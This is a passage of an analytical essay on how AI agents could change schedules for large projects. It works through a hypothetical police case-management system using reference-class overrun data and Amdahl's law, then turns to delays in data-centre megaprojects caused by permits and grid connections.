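Suppose a national police force wants to replace its case management system, as the FBI did. Work starts in January 2027, and the plan allows 48 months, so the system should be ready at the end of 2030.

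The reference class is public-sector IT projects, which Budzier and Flyvbjerg found typically take 24% longer than planned. An overrun of that size would stretch the project to about 60 months and move the finish to the end of 2031. The worst sixth of projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2011 sample ran almost 70% late on average, which would move the finish to October 2033. The 24% figure may be too low, because most projects in these samples were much smaller and the FBI's Sentinel system ran about 70% late.

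Now suppose that AI agents build the system. Divide the 60 months into building, which agents can speed up, and everything that happens at the pace of people, such as agreeing what the system should do, security approval, trials with officers and training. If agents build s times as fast as people, Amdahl's law gives

total time = building time / s + time at people's pace

If agents do 30 months of the work ten times as fast and the other 30 months don't speed up, the project takes 30/10 + 30 = 33 months and finishes in September 2029. The factor of ten comes from Cotra's rough estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, and the even split is a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time.

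| Assumption | Earlier finish | Later finish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work done at people's pace | 25%: August 2028 | 75%: November 2030 | 27 months |
| When agents can do the building | January 2027: September 2029 | July 2029: November 2030 | 14 months |
| How late similar projects run | 24%: September 2029 | 70%: September 2030 | 12 months |
| Which part runs late | building: April 2029 | people's part: March 2030 | 11 months |
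| How fast agents build | 100 times: July 2029 | 3 times: April 2030 | 10 months |

The date depends most on the share of work done at people's pace. Raising building speed a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves only three months, because the tenfold increase already cuts building to three months. The low value of 3 in the last row is roughly what the police force would get if its staff reviewed every change and rejected half of them.

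The second row depends on the longest piece of work that one agent has to do without a handover. The leading agents have an 80% horizon of about four hours. If the system required an 80% horizon of a work-year, agents would reach it in July 2029 on the current trend. People would build until then, and agents would do the rest. If 80 hours were enough, as Cotra conjectures, agents could take over in March 2028 and the project would finish in April 2030.

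The project could also finish sooner than forecast. Agents might prepare the security documents or train officers, which would move work out of the slow part. Or the police force could approve a version after a month of trials instead of six. Those changes would save more time than a better coding model, but they depend on how the police force makes decisions.

A planner could make a much worse forecast from the same facts by dividing the 48-month plan by ten, on the grounds that agents are ten times as fast, and promising the system in about five months. When the system arrived after 33 months, the schedule overrun would be nearly 600%, even though the project had gone faster than any human team could have managed. Early AI-run projects may well have very large percentage overruns for this reason.

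### Data centres and other physical work

AI agents run in data centres, and many of these are megaprojects. One in Saline, Michigan, which Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI, will cost $16 billion, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). Agents can help design such a building, but they do not lay its foundations or run a power line to it. If design and paperwork take a tenth of a 36-month schedule, doing that part ten times as fast saves about three months.

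Data-centre projects have a poor recent record. Between January and mid-October 2026, at least 47 large American projects were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to win approval, according to a Financial Times report cited by 정승필 (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. Power supply and permits held up some sites of Stargate, the joint project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Patrizio (2026) gives a broader warning in his title, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*. Neither figure measures overruns, because the 47 combines late projects with cancelled ones and omits smaller projects, and the 50% is an upper limit on what could happen.

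Permits and grid connections probably set the pace for both data centres and solar farms. This makes data centres harder to forecast than their many similar halls and racks would suggest, because repeating the halls, like repeating solar panels, does not speed up the utility. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that developers are turning to alternative technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

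The way buyers choose suppliers may be making promised delivery dates less reliable. According to the Financial Times, AI companies in a hurry for computing power relied on some suppliers with little experience, without properly checking whether their projects were feasible. Choosing whoever promises the earliest date tends to favour overoptimistic suppliers, as choosing the lowest bid does. One contract to follow is Anthropic's $45 billion deal with the British company Nscale, which Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale cannot raise the money for its West Virginia data centre or misses the delivery deadline.
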